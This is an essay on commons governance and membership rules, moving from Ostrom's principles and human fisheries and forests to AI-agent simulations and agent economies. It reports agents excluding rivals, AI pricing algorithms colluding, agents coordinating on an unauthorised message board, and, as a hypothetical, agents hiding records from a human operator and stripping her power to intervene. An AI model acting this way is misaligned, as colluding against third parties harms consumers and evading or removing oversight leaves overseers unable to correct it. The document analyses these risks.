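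Shrimp farmers, not cockle gatherers, bulldozed the mangroves. One young member of an association without a concession told Beitl that concessions should prevent deforestation without preventing people from working. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, a community could have the right to exclude shrimp farms while other gatherers kept their rights of access and withdrawal. This would protect the mangroves and let the gatherers keep working, though too many gatherers might still deplete the cockles.

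### Ways to reduce the harm

Members can let outsiders in at certain times. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* describes a comparison of five Ugandan forests by Abwoli Yabezi Banana of Makerere University. The forest with the least illegal harvesting let local people collect forest products once a week. Batwa, a people who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering, still lived inside that forest but not the other four, so weekly access may not have been the reason. In a village in Gujarat, women argued with the guard so persistently that he threatened to resign, and the committee then agreed to open the forest for a few days a year. A few days may not be enough, since women in many villages with such rules still ran short of wood.

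Charging for access brings in money for guards, but it can exclude the same people again. Some groups in Nepal and the Indian hills auctioned their grass, and Agarwal observed that people who could not afford to bid got none, even if they had helped protect it. Giving poor women a patch of their own worked better for them in the few places where it was tried. None of these examples shows whether a modest fee for outsiders, like the one Fernández-Giménez proposed for Mongolian herders, would protect a resource.

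Another approach is to make people need the resource less. Libois and colleagues found that Nepalese villagers widely installed biogas plants, which produce cooking gas from dung, in areas where forest groups were spreading. A household that cooks with gas takes less wood from every forest, so the cutting doesn't move from one forest to another. But the poorest households have few cattle, and so little dung for a plant. Beitl and Gaibor recommend creating other sources of income wherever concessions displace gatherers, though they have no trial showing how well this would work.

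Affected people could also have seats on the committee that makes the rules. Reserved seats alone often achieve little. Four years after West Bengal changed its rules to admit women, barely two-fifths of members in one set of groups knew about the change. Women's activity seems to matter more than whether they hold a committee seat. Statistical work on Indian forest groups has linked women's participation to better control of illegal grazing and felling, and the effect was stronger for women who helped to protect the forest than for women on committees. Agarwal cites research on twelve Himalayan forest councils, where all four robust councils had active women's associations. She later argued that having enough women involved can improve results even before they organise around shared interests. All this evidence concerns women in the villages that control the forests, and it may not apply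 to outsiders from the next village.

Nested governance, Ostrom's eighth principle, could give those outsiders somewhere to complain. Suppose two villages send delegates to a district council. If one village closes its forest and the people it shuts out start cutting in the other village's forest, the council can ask the first village to open its forest on some days or help pay for the second village's patrols. The first village's members have little reason to offer either on their own, because the people harmed by the closure can't vote at their meetings.

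The evidence for this is thin. Nesting had the weakest link with success in Cox and colleagues' comparison, which did not measure what happened to a commons' neighbours. Beitl and Gaibor describe an evaluation of Ecuador's concessions which suggested that technical help and support from the authorities were critical in resolving conflicts. But the government grants concessions to recognised associations, so an independent gatherer has nobody to represent him to the authorities. When Beitl invited independent gatherers in Hualtaco to a discussion, none came, and the association members who did spent much of the time blaming the independents for the decline of the fishery.

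Some Ecuadorian officials wanted to require every gatherer to join an association, but Beitl warned that this could amount to coercion because many gatherers distrusted institutions of any kind. A higher council might do more good by watching both sides of a boundary. Eisenbarth and colleagues suggest monitoring more of the forest, or making it harder to predict which parts will go unchecked. A council that covers several villages could do this more easily than a single village, but the researchers' trial did not test this.

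## What AI agents have done about membership in shared-resource experiments

Almost all the evidence about AI agents comes from simulations, in which researchers decide what the resource is, who starts with access to it, and what agents can do to each other. In a few, agents can keep others away from the resource or expel a member.

### Ostrom's principles as computer rules

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) turned the first six of Ostrom's principles into rules that a program could carry out. The rules were intended for systems such as water networks and cloud computing, where decisions come too fast for a person to make each one.

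The agents draw on a common pool that refills over time. Members fill three offices. The head shares out the resource, the gatekeeper admits applicants, and the monitor reports anyone who takes too much. An institution can admit every qualified applicant or let the gatekeeper choose. It can decide expulsions by vote or leave them to one agent.

Nothing physically stops outsiders from taking from the pool, so the monitor checks them too, and checking uses up some of the resource. When all six principles apply, a member caught taking too much loses access for a while, may appeal, and faces expulsion only after further offences. But an outsider caught taking anything drops out of the simulation at once, as a warning to the rest.

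Pitt and colleagues found that Ostrom's principles helped electronic institutions last and keep their members. They called the principles necessary and sufficient for such institutions to endure, a stronger claim than Ostrom made for human ones. The researchers programmed how far each agent complied and when it changed its behaviour, and they fixed the membership at the start of each run, so no agent could join later. The agents could vote on how to share the resource, but they had not chosen to have a boundary.

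### Agents that learned to guard apples

The agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) have no institution. They move around a grid collecting apples. If more than four apples remain close to an empty spot, a new one has a 10 per cent chance of growing there at each step. The chance is 1 per cent with one or two apples nearby and zero with none, so a stripped patch stays bare until the next game. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. The agent that fires gets no reward for this and loses time aiming.

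The agents learned by trial and error over thousands of games. At first they wandered at random, and apples were plentiful. After about 900 games they had become so good at harvesting that they began to strip the map, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games. By then the agents had learned that using the beam to put a rival out of the game left more apples for themselves, and with fewer agents on the map at once, the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the game ended.

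In another version, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a small part of the map, kept the others out and harvested there without exhausting the apples, while the other eleven generally exhausted the apples elsewhere. This fits Ostrom's argument that restraint is worthwhile only if somebody can turn others away. But the territory had a single owner, so it was closer to private property than to a commons.

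When every agent had the beam, the harvest was most unequal on maps where walls left each region with a single entrance, which made the regions easy to guard. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. Late in training, each agent did better by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the group collected the most when seven agents did not use it.

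These agents could not talk or make agreements, and using the beam was the only way one agent could act directly on another. They may have turned to exclusion partly because they had no other remedy.

### A greedy newcomer

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested agents built on large language models in GovSim, a simulation in which the agents can negotiate. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then learn what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. When the lake is full, each agent can therefore catch 10 tons a month without reducing the stock. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

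Most of the models the researchers tested ruined the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. The researchers then used GPT-4o to test how a newcomer would affect an established group. Four agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined. The fifth knew nothing of the group's history, and the researchers had told it to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare.

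| Average result | Five ordinary agents from the start | Four agents, then a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted twelve months | 8 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Total harvest per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality of harvests (100 is perfect equality) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

A difference of three runs in fifteen could easily be chance. Some of the inequality may also be due to the newcomer missing the first three months. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large harvest in its first month, and the others then talked it into taking less. They had no way to refuse it entry or expel it, so the test gives some idea of the damage a greedy newcomer can do but doesn't show whether the group would have shut it out if it could.

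Later experiments gave agents more ways to govern themselves, but researchers still chose who took part. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), simulated agents proposed and voted on a harvest limit and chose whom to punish. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Candidates proposed policies, and the winner's policy guided the group, though each agent still decided its own catch. Elected leadership raised the researchers' measure of social welfare by 55.4 per cent and survival time by 128.6 per cent. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) instead examined when a group begins to take more than the resource replaces, and whether the group could still have sustained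 the resource under the same conditions.

Restraint may be harder in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for several games, including one about a shared resource, and tested them in groups of up to 256. The models wrote some strategies to benefit the group and others to benefit the individual. When simulated users could copy whichever setup had earned more, selfish strategies came to dominate in the larger groups, and everyone did badly. Each player knew how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so the group could hardly have excluded an offender.

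### A fishery whose members can expel one another

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents make binding laws about their own membership. Five agents share a fishery much like GovSim's, for up to twelve rounds. A round goes like this:

1. Each agent decides how much to catch. It needs seven units of fish a round to survive. If it catches less, it draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good.
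2. The agents discuss what to do. Each may propose one law, written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move savings between agents or a common treasury, or remove a member.
3. Software tries out each law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks the game's basic constraints, its author can revise it up to twice.
4. The agents vote. Each ballot gives a one-sentence summary of the law and lists anything it would change immediately, including the name of anyone it would remove.
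5. A law that wins a majority takes effect and runs again every round until the agents repeal it.

Rehm set three levels of scarcity. Under abundance, a full lake can yield 50 units a round, and the five agents need only 35. Under duress, the lake shrinks until it yields 32.5, so all five can survive only if they save some of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, the yield falls to 28, exactly enough for four agents.

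Eight models, several of them small and inexpensive, each played five runs at every level. Rehm counted a run as successful if the group reached round twelve without anyone starving. Expelled agents did not count as starved, so a group could succeed by expelling members.

| Level of scarcity | Successful runs without lawmaking | Successful runs with lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 40 (75.0%) |
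| Duress | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 2 of 40 (5.0%) |
| Fatal scarcity | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Self-government seemed to help under abundance, but the gap is not statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons of this kind that Rehm made (p = 0.21). The uncorrected result is significant (p = 0.035), but making more comparisons raises the odds that at least one will look significant by chance. The models also differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

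Under fatal scarcity, the agents could have saved the fishery by expelling one member early. They often proposed expulsions but seldom approved them. Across the three levels, they voted on 2,171 valid proposals. Of these, 366 would have immediately removed an agent named on the ballot, and six (1.6 per cent) passed. Of the proposals to limit catches, 35.4 per cent passed.

Many of the bills to expel agents went further than the shortage seemed to require, so the agents were not simply too kind to expel anyone. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills that named someone would have removed two or more agents at once, and only one of those 91 passed. Agents that a bill would remove voted for it 6 per cent of the time, and those it would spare, 18 per cent. Agents usually supported a bill they had written if it turned out to remove somebody else, but rarely if it removed them.

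The only large expulsion that passed removed four of the five agents, including the one that proposed it. Three of the four had voted for it. The remaining agent fished alone until round twelve. This was the only one of the 40 runs under fatal scarcity to meet Rehm's definition of success, though few people would call a fishery with one agent left a thriving commons.

Rehm then tried three changes under fatal scarcity:

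| Change | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 40 |
| The agents reason at greater length | 11 of 40 |
| One agent can enact laws without a vote | 6 of 40 |
| The treasury starts with 100 units | 11 of 40 |

All eleven groups that succeeded with longer reasoning did so by reducing their membership, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with a treasury kept all five members. About 6 per cent of proposals from agents with a treasury could have removed someone, compared with 23 per cent from agents without one. Expulsion in this game therefore seems to be mostly a response to shortage, which the agents largely dropped when they could share savings instead.

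Expelling someone early seemed to help. All seven groups that first expelled a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that first did so much later. These numbers are small, and groups able to act early may have been more likely to succeed anyway.

### What made voters accept an expulsion

Some laws removed nobody at first but would do so if the fishery got worse. They passed more often than laws that named a victim, so Rehm tested the difference by having models vote on several versions of a law that one group had enacted. The law restricted fishing when the stock was low and then removed any agent that could not get enough to live on. When it would remove an agent at once and the ballot named that agent, 8 per cent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 per cent when it would remove someone only if the stock fell further and the ballot named nobody.

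That comparison changes both the timing and the name. In a follow-up, Rehm varied them separately:

| When the removal would happen | Approval if the ballot named the agent | Approval if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Only if the stock fell further | 33.0% | 55.0% |

The timing of a removal affected approval more than naming the agent to be removed did. Naming mattered mainly when the named agent was the voter. For a deferred removal, naming another agent lowered approval from 56 to 51 per cent, while naming the voter lowered it from 54 to 15 per cent.

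About two-thirds of the voters who saw the summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most of them had noticed it. Showing voters the program itself reduced approval of both versions, but 35 per cent still favoured the deferred one, compared with 4 per cent for the other.

Some of this preference may be reasonable, because a deferred law may never remove anyone. In the full games, only 24 of the 66 deferred laws that groups enacted were in runs that later removed a member, compared with 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim at the vote. People also find it easier to agree to a penalty before they know who will suffer it. Some newcomers to the Philippine zanjeras sign by-laws that allow the association to expel them, presumably without expecting it to happen.

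Rehm used another set of ballots to see how the instructions affected the vote. Every ballot proposed the same law, which would immediately remove one named agent. Some voters first read a short note. The table shows approval across all three levels of scarcity.

| Note before the ballot | Votes to remove another agent | Votes to remove oneself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% |
| The removed agent will not survive long | 39.6% | 7.9% |
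| Removal requires a documented offence, public evidence and an earlier warning | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Sacrifice for the community is a virtue | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Put your own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% |

The note about due process protected other agents much better than the warning that the removed agent would not survive long. But the proposed law met none of the note's conditions, so voters may have been following an instruction rather than showing concern for fairness. Even with the note, more than a fifth of votes favoured removing another agent.

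The note about sacrifice had the largest effect on voters' willingness to leave. Under fatal scarcity, voters accepted their own removal in 91 per cent of votes after that note, compared with 2.5 per cent after the note about self-interest. Besides appealing to duty, the sacrifice note endorsed removal and promised that the group's survival would reward the sacrifice. The notes changed the votes so much that it makes little sense to describe these models' willingness to expel a member without stating their instructions.

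Ostrom's fifth principle, that penalties should start small, would normally require a warning before an expulsion. But Rehm's agents usually expelled members to reduce their numbers. Several of the expulsion laws he prints remove agents based on their place on a list, time in the game or inability to catch enough, rather than for breaking a rule. Human commons have usually controlled their numbers at entry, by limiting new households or shares, and reserved expulsion for offenders.

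### Membership without newcomers

Rehm's experiment concerns the expulsion of members rather than the exclusion of outsiders. Unlike an outsider who asks to join, a removed agent had belonged to the group and had a vote on the law under which it was removed. It also could not fish in secret afterwards, so the group never needed patrols, whereas an outsider who is refused may come anyway.

Agents in Rehm's game could set a maximum number of members, but nobody was waiting to join. Some still wrote laws as though newcomers existed. One law that passed would remove the newest members first "to protect the established community", while the law that expelled four agents gave the newest members priority to stay. Since all five agents had started together, neither rule could work as described. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote both laws, so they don't show that it had a settled view about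 newcomers.

None of the experiments described here lets agents decide whether to admit a newcomer, either a human or another AI system:

| Experiment | Could agents keep others out or remove them? | Could anyone join during a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt and colleagues | Yes, under rules the researchers wrote | No |
| Perolat and colleagues | Yes, for 25 steps at a time | No |
| Piatti and colleagues | No | Yes, but the researchers added the newcomer |
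| Faulkner and colleagues | No | No |
| Willis and colleagues | No | No |
| Rehm | Yes, by majority vote | No |

Other experiments may have allowed it. GovSim can accommodate human players, but Piatti and colleagues put language models in every role.

A game with fixed membership cannot show how cooperative agents treat outsiders. An agent that never overfishes might admit outsiders or turn them away, but it never meets any in such a game.

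Rehm's fishery could be adapted to test why a group refuses newcomers. Under abundance, the lake can supply 50 units and seven agents need 49, so two newcomers could join the five members without anyone starving, though each member's sustainable catch would fall from 10 units to about 7. Under fatal scarcity, the lake cannot feed even the existing members. If a group admitted applicants under abundance and refused them under scarcity, shortage would be the likely reason. If it refused them at both levels, the members might be protecting their larger catches or might simply not want outsiders. Researchers could help to separate these motives by including applicants who bring enough fish to cover their own needs.

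Experiments should also vary the applicants. A group might accept a copy of one of its members but refuse a human or a model from another company. Somebody also has to decide whether a copy counts as a new member, much as Japanese villages decided whether a household could divide. In the simulation in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026), the designers settled this in their rules, and the same work involved 40 economic participants under one set of rules and 24 under another.

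To resemble a real commons, the game would also have to let refused applicants fish without permission. Members would then have to decide how much to spend on keeping them out, and the researchers could see whether the group punished outsiders more harshly than its own members for the same offence.

Observation outside such games has so far added little about how agents become members. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents used an unauthorised message board in July 2026, that they joined simply by finding it, and that they coordinated through norms such as HOLD and VETO.

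## Whether institutions among AI agents would need to exclude humans or other systems

No experiment has yet let AI agents decide whom to admit, so the case for expecting them to exclude humans or other AI systems rests on an analogy with human commons. It goes like this:

1. Agents share resources that use can deplete.
2. An agent gains nothing by taking less if outsiders take what it leaves.
3. An institution among agents will therefore last only if it can keep outsiders away from the resource.
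4. Humans and other AI systems are outsiders, so the institution will exclude them.

The reasoning about restraint holds for only some of the resources that agents share. The case for excluding humans is weaker still, because an agent usually acts for a person or organisation (its principal) that often owns the resource and has no wish to compete for it.

### What agents can use up

Agents that work together may draw on the same computing time, money or memory. Many online services also set a quota, which limits how many requests an account can send in a given period. Use affects these resources in different ways:

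| What agents share | What one agent's use does to the others | Does restraint today leave more for later? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Makes them wait | No, because an idle hour is lost |
| A request quota | Brings the group closer to its limit | Only until the quota resets |
| A budget | Leaves less to spend | Yes |
| Space in a shared memory | Leaves less room until somebody deletes something | Yes |
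| A dataset or a trained model | Nothing, because a copy leaves the original intact | The question does not arise |

Heavy use of a processor cluster by agents today does not reduce the hours it can supply tomorrow. The cluster can become crowded, like the fishing ground in the effort model, but overuse cannot make it collapse like a fish stock. Members who agree to limit their use still lose out if outsiders take the hours they free up.

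Garrido-Merchán (2026) takes a similar view in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. Of the resources that go into AI, computing and the energy that powers it are the ones where one person's use most clearly leaves less for others. People also have to document, store and update data and models, and the labor for this is scarce.

Computing time is also easy to meter and refuse, so Garrido-Merchán regards exclusion as the default. The analogy with a fishery is less exact here, because a computer uses almost no resources to reject a request that lacks a valid key. Members of a computing pool would therefore need no night patrols like those on Pemba.

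Other shared resources suffer mainly from what people add. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) describes the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, as one of these. Programmers gain status by getting their code accepted, but every contribution may bring in new faults. In 2021, after researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted faulty code, the kernel's leaders banned everyone with one of the university's email addresses from contributing. The ban covered people who had nothing to do with the research, but it applied only to contributions, so everyone at the university could still run Linux.

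One false entry in a memory shared by AI agents can mislead every agent that reads it. The agents that share it might therefore set separate rules for reading and writing, as Wikipedia and open-source projects do.

Humans and AI agents sometimes compete for the same resources. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. It also warns that profit-seeking companies may deploy agents that use or manage communication networks, web services and natural resources, and that without governance these agents may exhaust the resources or leave them accessible only to a few powerful parties. In such cases, agents could exclude people without any membership rule, by taking the resources first.

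### Whether Ostrom's principles carry over

Wilson, Ostrom and Cox (2013) argued in *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* that the eight principles apply to most human groups whose members must work together towards a shared goal. Their reasoning comes partly from evolutionary theory. Within a group, a member who benefits without contributing does better than the rest, but a group of contributors does better than a group of freeloaders. The principles make it hard to gain at the expense of fellow members, so members get ahead mainly when the group succeeds. This reasoning doesn't depend on the group managing a natural resource or on its members being human.

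Outside natural resources, there is much more theory than evidence. One example is a programme in Binghamton, New York, for teenagers who had failed at least three classes the year before. The organisers kept the students together at a single site to give them a sense of belonging, involved them in decisions, and responded to misbehaviour with penalties that started small. In a randomised comparison, these students did far better than similar students elsewhere, and they matched the average student on state exams. But the programme changed many things at once and the students had no resource to defend, so the result is weak evidence about boundaries.

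Wilson and his co-authors thought a group could have a clear boundary even if its membership changed. A hunter-gatherer might belong to one party for a hunt and another for a raid, as long as everyone knew who belonged to each. AI agents could likewise join one group for a ten-minute task and another for the next.

They also named groups that can do without some of the principles: close relatives, people who have already proved their generosity to one another, and people in an emergency where everyone gains hugely from cooperating. Copies of one model that work for the same principal resemble extremely close relatives. Such a group might not need monitoring or penalties to prevent selfishness, but it might still need monitoring to catch mistakes.

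Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that even copies working for rival firms might cooperate, because each can reason that a sufficiently similar agent will make the same choice it does. But an agent's instructions can matter more than its origin. The newcomer that harmed the fishery in GovSim was instructed to maximise its own profit.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the principles to organisations in which humans and AI systems work together. Both are inside the organisation, and the paper's version of the first principle requires a clear division of responsibility and authority between them, along with a record of what the AI can and cannot do. Humans can override the AI's decisions, and penalties for an AI system that breaks the rules range from mild correction to deactivation.

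Harré supports this with cases such as Maine's lobster gangs, algorithmic trading firms and the body that coordinates internet domain names. He chose them to illustrate his framework, so they show that people can describe these organisations in Ostrom's terms, but not that an organisation of AI agents would fail without her principles.

### Copies and false names

AI agents have a reason to set stricter entry rules than most human groups need, because they can be copied quickly. A firm can start a hundred copies of an agent in minutes, while a village has years to notice that its population is growing.

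Imagine that five firms each run one agent on a shared cluster, which supplies 1,000 hours of processor time a day. Demand always exceeds supply. The firms pay equal amounts towards the running costs, and each agent gets 200 hours. One firm then starts four more copies of its agent without paying any more. The table shows how many hours that firm would receive under three rules:

| How the pool divides its hours | One agent | Five agents, openly from one firm | Five agents posing as five firms |
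|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among agents | 200 | 556 | 556 |
| Equally among firms | 200 | 200 | 556 |
| In proportion to payment | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If the pool counts agents, the firm nearly triples its hours and each of the other four firms drops to 111 hours. Those four firms then have a strong reason to make copies too. Counting firms instead solves this problem, much as counting households did in Japanese villages, but it works only if the five names can be traced to one firm.

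*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that any system for sharing resources fairly must defend against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. It describes digital credentials that would let an agent prove things about itself. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that an agent had completed its past sales honestly. Another agent could check the signature instantly, but the statement would be only as reliable as the marketplace that signed it.

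Checks that take little effort do not by themselves prevent false names. One identity system that Tomašev and colleagues describe derives an agent's name directly from a cryptographic key. It requires no registration, which makes it convenient for disposable agents. Others can use the key to confirm that the same agent has come back, but not that two agents have different owners.

An agent that can change its name can escape its record. Harré gives an example of graduated penalties based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate and each can always avoid a year in jail by defecting. A player's penalty grows with the number of times it has defected. If each earlier defection adds half a year, the fourth defection brings a penalty of a year and a half, which is more than the year it avoids. But an agent that takes a new name after every second defection never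 faces a penalty of more than half a year, so it gains every time. Ostrom's principle that penalties should start small therefore depends on members being able to recognise one another.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood as a defence. Some benefits would go only to an agent whose controller could show that she was a unique human, perhaps through an iris scan or through connections to people the system had already verified. This rule would exclude agents with no human controller, and also people who cannot or will not prove who they are.

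Dividing the hours by payment avoids the problem of identity, since a firm gains nothing by splitting one payment among five names. The Philippine zanjeras similarly divided the work along with the shares. But the richest firm can buy most of the pool. Some file-sharing networks have based access on another kind of contribution. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) describes how users first refused to share files with people who shared none, and how designers could then build this rule into the network by slowing service to freeloaders. A network with this rule can admit strangers because their service depends on their contributions.

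Agents might also turn away newcomers whose habits differ from their own. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. A group could instead teach such a newcomer the local convention, as some zanjeras explained their duties to new members.

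Some exclusion may have no practical purpose. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which agents spontaneously learned to favour members of their own group. If that happened in a real institution, it could exclude more outsiders than protecting the resource requires.

### Who needs which rights in the pool

Most of these reasons concern other AI agents, which may want the same processors. The firms' employees want the agents to get their work done and may never need cluster time themselves.

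The members also depend on people to enforce their boundary. The firms rent the cluster, hold its keys and can cut off an agent that refuses to obey the rules. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar dependence in Buffalo, New York, where residents formed block clubs to reverse the decline of their streets. The clubs could not write their own building rules. They persuaded most owners to make repairs and relied on city inspectors and a housing court judge to deal with the rest. If agents locked out their principals, they would be excluding the only people able to enforce their rules. This inference holds only while humans control the keys and the machines. Agents that could issue keys or rent processors for themselves would depend on people much less.

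Schlager and Ostrom's five rights help to show what different parties would need. Consider an operator whom the firms employ to supervise the pool, a bystander who lives near the data centre, and an agent from a sixth firm. The following division would protect both the pool and the operator's ability to supervise it:

| Right | What it means in the pool | Operator | Bystander | Sixth firm's agent |
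|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter the system and read its records | Yes | A public summary at most | The terms for joining |
| Withdrawal | Run jobs | Not necessary | No | Not unless the members admit it |
| Management | Change the limits and stop jobs | Yes | No | No |
| Exclusion | Issue and cancel keys | Yes | No | No |
| Alienation | Sell or lease a firm's place | No, the firms keep this | No | No |

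The operator can supervise the pool without using any of it, whereas people usually gain the right to harvest before they gain a say in the rules. If the agents voted to stop her from running her own jobs, she would lose some computing time, but she could still read the records and overturn the vote.

It would be far more serious if the agents hid the records from her or took away her power to change the rules. She would not know which job to stop without the records, and she could not act on any misuse of the pool she saw without the power to intervene. Either change would remove human oversight, even if the agents let her use as many hours as she liked. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises an economics paper which concludes that people's ability to control and benefit from an economy run largely by machines will depend on how well they monitor and verify what the machines do.

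Refusing her computing time could weaken oversight if the software that checks the agents runs on the same cluster, because a ban on her jobs would also stop the checks. The firms could prevent this by reserving a few hours a day for inspection and giving the agents no control over that time.

The bystander has no oversight to lose, but the pool may still affect her. Garrido-Merchán points out that data centres compete with their neighbours for electricity and sometimes for cooling water. Giving her processor time would not help with that. She would need some influence over where the data centre draws its power and water, probably through a local government or regulator.

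Excluding the sixth firm would work much as exclusion does in a fishery. If the members admitted its agent on equal terms, each firm's share would fall from 200 hours a day to 167. They would lose nothing if the newcomer brought processors that added at least 200 hours a day. If they turned the firm away, it might rent computing time elsewhere or crowd a pool with weaker rules, as displaced cockle gatherers crowded the beds that remained open.

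### Where published designs draw the line

Tomašev and colleagues describe economies of AI agents by their permeability, meaning how much events inside the economy and events outside it can affect each other. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, as agents buy, sell and negotiate alongside people. They would prefer people to design one deliberately, with some insulation. They worry most about a crash like the one in 2010, when automated trading is thought to have made share prices collapse within minutes. If agents traded in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, a crisis among them might do less damage elsewhere.

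In this design, people build the barrier to protect themselves. Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because the agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to produce anything of value. Insulation is also hard to arrange, because no single company or government controls how closely the two economies are connected.

One proposal would divide shared resources such as computing power by auction. Every user would start with the same amount of virtual money, and her agent would bid on her behalf. The aim is for nobody to prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to her own. Prices can limit use without a list of members, but equal budgets still require a boundary, because someone has to check that each user collects only one. More capable agents might also bid better, and people without agents would need some other form of representation.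 *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a smaller-scale trial in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, and gain or lose money according to what they contribute.

The strictest exclusion that Tomašev and colleagues discuss applies to AI agents rather than people. Regulators could cancel the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents.

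Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, put the boundary around information. Each agent in their design keeps a private memory suited to its own job. A note enters the shared memory only after somebody reviews the evidence for it and approves it. Rejected and outdated notes stay open to inspection so people can see what the system got wrong. The paper compares the arrangement to a commons, with a human or an agreed procedure as the final arbiter of disputes.

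They report on one working system. Before it had these rules, three false but plausible entries sat in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. By April 2026 the shared memory held 12 records of events, ten of them approved, and eight general principles, all approved by the human operator. Having a person decide is slow, and that person's biases carry over into the memory. An agent later made something up despite the rules, and the system gained a new rule about when to abstain. The case shows that the arrangement can work, but there was no comparison group to show whether it works better than others.

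Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy covers institutions that share data, computing, models, knowledge or energy. His examples include data cooperatives, publicly funded supercomputers and groups that build open models. People and organisations run all of these institutions and use them to govern AI. They are useful precedents for sharing a cluster, but they don't show whom AI agents would exclude if the agents were in charge.

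| Design | What it keeps out | What humans do |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Unregistered agents, false identities and some financial shocks | Hold the budgets, set the rules and cancel credentials |
| Cuadros and colleagues | Unapproved notes | Approve or reject what enters the shared memory |
| Garrido-Merchán | Depends on the institution | Make up the membership |
| Harré | Nobody in particular | Share the work, override decisions and deactivate systems |

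Other work treats membership as a question to settle before agents interact. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes institutions for agents across the internet and places Ostrom's first principle under "citizenship", the function that determines which agents count as members. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) defines a society of agents as one with shared rules imposed by the platform or system that hosts them. By this definition, independent agents that meet on the open internet without shared rules are not a society, however often they interact.

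If the company that runs the platform makes the rules, the agents may have no right to exclude anyone. They would be closer to Schlager and Ostrom's authorised users, who harvest within limits that others set. In that case, the company would decide whom to exclude.

### Harm to people outside the agreement

Agents can harm outsiders without barring them from anything. Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that better cooperation could hurt those "excluded from the cooperating set". They based this mainly on human examples. Anonymous online markets and their reputation systems help criminals trust one another, bidders at an auction can agree to keep prices down, and a country that becomes more united may be more dangerous to its rivals. These examples do not show how often AI agents will cooperate in ways that harm others.

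Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, often at the expense of a third party. They cite evidence from Germany, where many petrol stations began using price-setting algorithms in 2017. Researchers found that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Other theoretical and empirical studies suggest that pricing algorithms can learn to collude without being told to. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that agents based on language models can also settle on prices above the competitive level without human direction.

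The drivers who paid more for petrol could still buy as much as they liked. Their loss resembles that of villagers whose neighbours cut wood on their land. Opening the membership would not have helped, since a third station that also charged high prices would have left drivers no better off. Competition between the stations protects drivers, as does a regulator who can see how the algorithms set prices.

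Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that large and widely shared improvements in cooperation would do more good than harm. They argued that those who cooperate gain directly, while improvements in people's ability to threaten one another should partly cancel out. They also noted that larger, more inclusive groups have often outperformed smaller ones that preyed on their rivals. Their hypothesis would not cover a few firms whose agents cooperated only with one another, because those improvements would not be widely shared.

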